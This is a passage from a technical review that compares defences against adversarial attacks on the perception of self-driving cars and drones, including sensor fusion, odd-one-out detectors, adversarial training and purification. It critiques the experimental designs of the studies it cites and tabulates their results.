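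The test attacks also differed in strength. Wang and colleagues computed a new alteration for every image, whereas Tu and colleagues used one object for all scenes. A model can learn to ignore one family of rooftop objects more easily than alterations that change with every image.

The training methods may also matter. To save time, Wang and colleagues computed each training attack in a single step. Models trained this way sometimes resist single-step attacks but fail against the multi-step attacks used in testing. No one appears to have compared both training methods on the same model against the same attacks, so it is unknown how much each difference matters.

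Later work supports parts of both studies. *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations* (2023) reports that altered images harmed fused models less than camera-only ones, although alterations to both images and laser points still affected the fused models. *Sensor Adversarial Traits* (2021) concludes from tests of one fusion model that a second sensor gives only limited protection. Cheng and colleagues optimised camera patches for six fusion models and defeated all of them, which suggests that fusion's advantage shrinks as attacks improve.

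*Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (2025) addresses uneven training. It finds that some of a model's inputs are more vulnerable than others and that this difference strongly affects the whole model's robustness, so it proposes adjusting the training for each input. That could reduce the harm Wang and colleagues observed, but the method still needs to be tested on driving data.

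### Finding the sensor that disagrees

A fused model can also learn to identify the sensor under attack and leave it out. Yang, Lin and colleagues built such a system in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022) and tested it on KITTI with three inputs: a camera image, a distance image from LiDAR and a distance image computed from a pair of cameras.

A separate network extracts features from each input. A detector, called the odd-one-out network, compares the three sets of features and outputs four probabilities, one for each input being the altered one and one for all three being clean. The system also has four small fusion networks. Three of them each leave out a different input, and the last uses everything. The final features are a weighted sum:

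$$z_{\text{output}} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} o_i\, e_i(z)$$

Here z stands for the features of all three inputs, eᵢ is the output of fusion network i, and oᵢ is the corresponding probability. If the detector assigns a 95% probability to the camera image having been altered, the fusion network that ignores the camera gets 95% of the weight, so the altered image can influence the result only through the remaining 5%.

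Yang and colleagues trained the detector and the fusion networks on attacks against the complete system but left the three feature extractors unchanged, so only about 3.3% of the model's parameters needed adversarial training. The system combines detection, robust training and sensor fusion, although the robust training covers only the last stages.

The attacker in the tests knew the whole system and could change every value in one input by up to 16 of 256 levels. The table shows average precision for cars, from 0 to 100:

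| System | No attack | Attack on camera image | Attack on LiDAR | Attack on stereo distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fusion | 93.5 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Fusion with robust training | 71.4 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 9.4 |
| Fusion with robust training and learned sensor weights | 89.4 | 57.2 | 46.5 | 41.6 |
| Complete system, detector replaced by random output | 90.1 | 17.9 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Complete system | 90.6 | 85.1 | 87.8 | 89.8 |
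| Fusion of the two clean inputs only | – | 90.4 | 93.2 | 92.8 |

Plain fusion failed even though two of the three inputs were always correct. Wang and colleagues found fused models more robust than single-sensor ones, but they saw the same failure under strong enough attacks.

The detector made the biggest difference. With it, the system came within about 3 to 5 points of a model that had the attacked input removed in advance. Precision under attack fell to roughly the level of plain fusion when the detector's output was replaced with random output. This control is harsher than removing the detector, because random weights also make the fusion networks work badly together. Learned sensor weights are the fairer comparison, and the complete system beat them by 28 to 48 points.

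The detector recognised clean input 96.2% of the time. A false alarm here is less serious than one that makes a car brake, because the system continues with two inputs. Without an attack, precision was 2.9 points lower than with plain fusion. When Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison on three splits of the data, the average drop was 1.5 points, less than the variation between splits.

**Testing only with weak attacks can hide the benefit of the complete system.** The researchers also tested the method on recognising actions in kitchen videos from images, motion and sound. When the attacker altered the images with full knowledge of the system, the complete system named the right verb in 48.0% of clips, compared with 26.0% for learned sensor weights. Against a weaker attack, developed on a separate image-only model, the figures were 58.0% and 56.9%.

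The results on the kitchen videos also show that the method needs inputs with overlapping information. An image and a soundtrack have less in common than a camera image and a distance image, and the detector wrongly flagged an input in a third of the clean clips. A drone with GPS, a barometer and a magnetometer would have the same problem.

For a car, the main weakness is the assumption that an attacker alters only one input. The stereo distances come from cameras, so a patch on a van would appear in the data behind two of the three inputs and could make both wrong. The detector might then exclude the LiDAR. *Agent-OBJ* (2026) shows that a single physically plausible object can degrade both camera-only object detectors and ones that fuse camera and LiDAR. Yang and colleagues tested only digital attacks and left physical attacks and attacks on several inputs to future work.

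*Uncertainty-Encoded Multi-Modal Fusion for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes UMoE, which estimates how uncertain each sensor's detections are and uses a small network to turn these estimates into weights for camera and LiDAR. Compared with the best earlier models of its type, UMoE improved performance by at most 10.67% in extreme weather, 5.40% when an attacker blinded a sensor and 3.17% under adversarial attack. These results aren't directly comparable with those of Yang and colleagues because the datasets and baselines differ. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if fog makes a model uncertain and a good adversarial example makes it confidently wrong.

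### Choosing a trained model to match the attack

*DPAD* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) switches among several trained models to suit the attack, as Panda and Guo did with drone policies. It applies the idea to software that predicts a drone's path and state from a series of past readings.

DPAD first estimates how strongly an attacker has disturbed the readings. The estimator's input includes features from a Gaussian mixture model, which represents the data as several overlapping bell-shaped clusters. DPAD then passes the readings to the defensive model that fits the estimated strength, or to the original model if the readings appear clean. Like other selectors, it therefore keeps most of the performance on clean readings.

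The extra features raised the share of variation in attack strength that the estimates account for (R²) from 68.5% to 94.3%. Under a mixture of attacks, DPAD reduced prediction errors by about 80%. It took 2.7 milliseconds per sample, which is fast enough for GPS readings but not for a drone's innermost control loop.

The 80% figure doesn't measure how much the selection contributes. Suppose an undefended model is wrong by 10 metres under attack, the best single defensive model by 3 metres and DPAD by 2. DPAD then reduces the error by 80%, but the best single model would have reduced it by 70% without an estimator. The abstract gives no result for the best single model and mentions no attack designed to mislead the estimator. An adaptive attacker would try to make a strong disturbance look like a clean input, so that DPAD sends it to the undefended model.

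In Panda and Guo's experiments, switching produced only about 5% more conflict-free flights than adversarial training did. The tasks differ, but this result is a reason not to attribute most of DPAD's improvement to selection.

### Weighting aerial sensors by the weather

In *Adversarial Defense in Aerial Detection*, Chen and Chu propose an Adaptive Defense Pipeline for aircraft that search for targets on the ground. The pipeline consists of sensor fusion and a human check. It has no attack detector, and the researchers deliberately leave out robust training.

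The aircraft carries an optical camera, an infrared camera and an imaging radar. The software averages their confidence that a target is present, using weights that depend on temperature, rain and cloud. For example, thick cloud lowers the weights of both cameras but not the radar's. If the average reaches 45%, a person looks at the images and decides.

In ten simulated missions, the optical camera alone reached 45% five times, the infrared camera six times, the radar eight times and the weighted average nine times. The one-mission difference between the radar and the weighted average could easily be chance, and the mean of the published values was higher for the radar (50.9%) than for the weighted average (48.1%). Every mission also had a target, so a system that always reported one would have scored ten out of ten.

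The simulation contained no adversarial examples either. Chen and Chu represented the attacks by drawing each sensor's confidence at random from a reduced range. The result shows that averaging evens out random variation. An attacker who knows the weather also knows the weights, and can attack the sensor with the largest weight.

### Single defences on one driving system

Comparing defences on the same system shows which weaknesses a combination would have to cover. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared defences on OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system with open-source software. They altered the image of the vehicle ahead in recorded drives and measured how much this changed the distance OpenPilot's model predicted.

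The table shows the average shift in metres under Auto-PGD, a stronger form of projected gradient descent and the most harmful attack in this test. A positive number means the vehicle ahead seems farther away than without the attack.

| Defence | 0–20 m | 20–40 m | 40–60 m | 60–80 m | Added time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 8.5 | – |
| Median blur | 25.6 | 6.7 | 1.4 | 2.2 | About 20 ms |
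| Fewer colour levels | 28.9 | 7.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | About 20 ms |
| Random resizing, padding or noise | 5.0 | −0.2 | −11.6 | −21.3 | About 20 ms |
| Adversarial training on four attacks | 5.8 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 1.5 | None |
| Purification with a diffusion model | 5.0 | −1.1 | −3.9 | −3.8 | 1–2 s |

Without a defence, a vehicle 15 metres ahead could appear almost 50 metres away. Randomisation largely corrected this at short range but made distant vehicles seem more than 20 metres too close, which could cause needless braking. Purification worked about as well at short range but was far too slow for a moving car. Large errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, so the average errors close to zero may make the results look better than they are.

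The defences seem to complement one another. Using randomisation below 40 metres and median blur beyond would give average shifts of 5.0, −0.2, 1.4 and 2.2 metres, slightly better overall than adversarial training. But the software would need the distance to choose between them, and the attack falsifies the distance. If a vehicle at 15 metres appears to be at 50, the software would apply the blur, which leaves an average error of 25.6 metres for vehicles that close. The combination would therefore need sensor fusion, for which a radar could measure the distance independently.

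Chen and colleagues consider adversarial training simple and effective, partly because it adds no delay. They also warn that it harms predictions at long range, citing an average error of −43 metres on images with random noise, the weakest of the attacks. Under the three stronger attacks, the same model's average error at that range was below 1.5 metres, so the −43 may be an outlier or a misprint.

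Their tests on stop signs give a better reason for caution. The researchers trained the object detector YOLOv8 on a mixture of four attacks and measured its average precision on a scale from 0 to 100. This training raised average precision under a fast single-step attack from 72.7 to 88.6. Against simulated stickers, it lowered the score from 89.0 to 82.0, although the share of signs found rose from 84% to 89%. Training on stickers alone reduced the score under the single-step attack to 40.8. Purification scored highest against all of these attacks, at 93.7 or more.

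Chen and colleagues conclude that no single defence is sufficient and suggest combining several, but they did not test a combination. They also appear to have generated the altered images once and reused them for every defence, so purification and randomisation probably look stronger than they would against an adaptive attack.

### Tests of all three parts together

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured separately how much robust training, fusion and detection each contribute to defending the same vehicle. Yang and colleagues come closest, but they compared only some of the eight combinations of these defences that a full test requires. They did not test the detector without adversarial training, or adversarial training on single-sensor models, so it is unclear whether a detector trained on ordinary sensor faults would have done almost as well.

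Other combined systems leave out at least one of the three defences. *A Joint Secure Mechanism of Multi-task Learning For A UAV Team* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses one neural network to detect false data in a team of drones, work out whether it affects the commands or the drones' status reports, and correct the commands. The network looks for patterns over time and between drones, so the behaviour of unaffected drones can reveal an attack on their neighbours. If only the status reports are false, the system does not change the commands, because the drone is still flying its planned route.

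Zeng and colleagues' system reduced deviation from the planned routes, measured as an area, by an average of 65.6% compared with an earlier method that detects attacks and corrects for them on individual drones. They also demonstrated the system on three real drones. They assume that the false data can pass an ordinary residual test, which makes the task harder, but they use no adversarial training. Detection and correction also use the same extracted features, so they could fail together.

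Practical obstacles help explain the gap. According to Sharifi and colleagues, researchers have tested few visual defences on real small drones, where vibration blurs the images and the battery limits computation. Sahu and colleagues note that closed-loop tests are still rare in research on attacks against self-driving cars. They suggest switching to a backup controller after their detector raises an alarm, but leave this to future work. Zhou and colleagues found that none of the camera-radar fusion methods they reviewed had explicitly considered attacks on the sensors.

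The table compares each combined defence with its best single component. It includes SpecGuard, whose ablation is the clearest closed-loop evidence that two layers can do much better together than either does alone. The studies use different measures, so only figures within the same row are comparable.

| Study | Parts combined | Best single result | Combined result | Adaptive attack | Closed loop |
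|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Robust training, fusion | Fusion alone, usually the most robust | Often less robust; small gains in some tests after joint training | Yes | No |
| Tu and colleagues | Robust training, fusion, feature denoising | Fusion alone: 49.8% of attacks succeed | 10.8% succeed | Not stated | No |
| Yang and colleagues, camera attack | Detection, fusion, robust training of the fusion stage | Fusion alone: precision of 14.3 | 85.1 (57.2 with learned weights instead of the detector) | Yes | No |
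| Xu and colleagues (DPAD) | Estimate of attack strength, robust training | Not given in the abstract | About 80% lower prediction error | Not stated | No |
| Chen and Chu | Fusion, human check | Radar alone: 8 of 10 targets | 9 of 10 | No | No |
| Zeng and colleagues | Detection, correction of commands | No single part; compared with an earlier combined method | 65.6% less deviation | Only against an ordinary residual test | Yes |
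| SpecGuard | State reconstruction, adversarially trained recovery policy | Reconstruction alone: 45.8% of missions recovered | 92.1% recovered | No | Yes |
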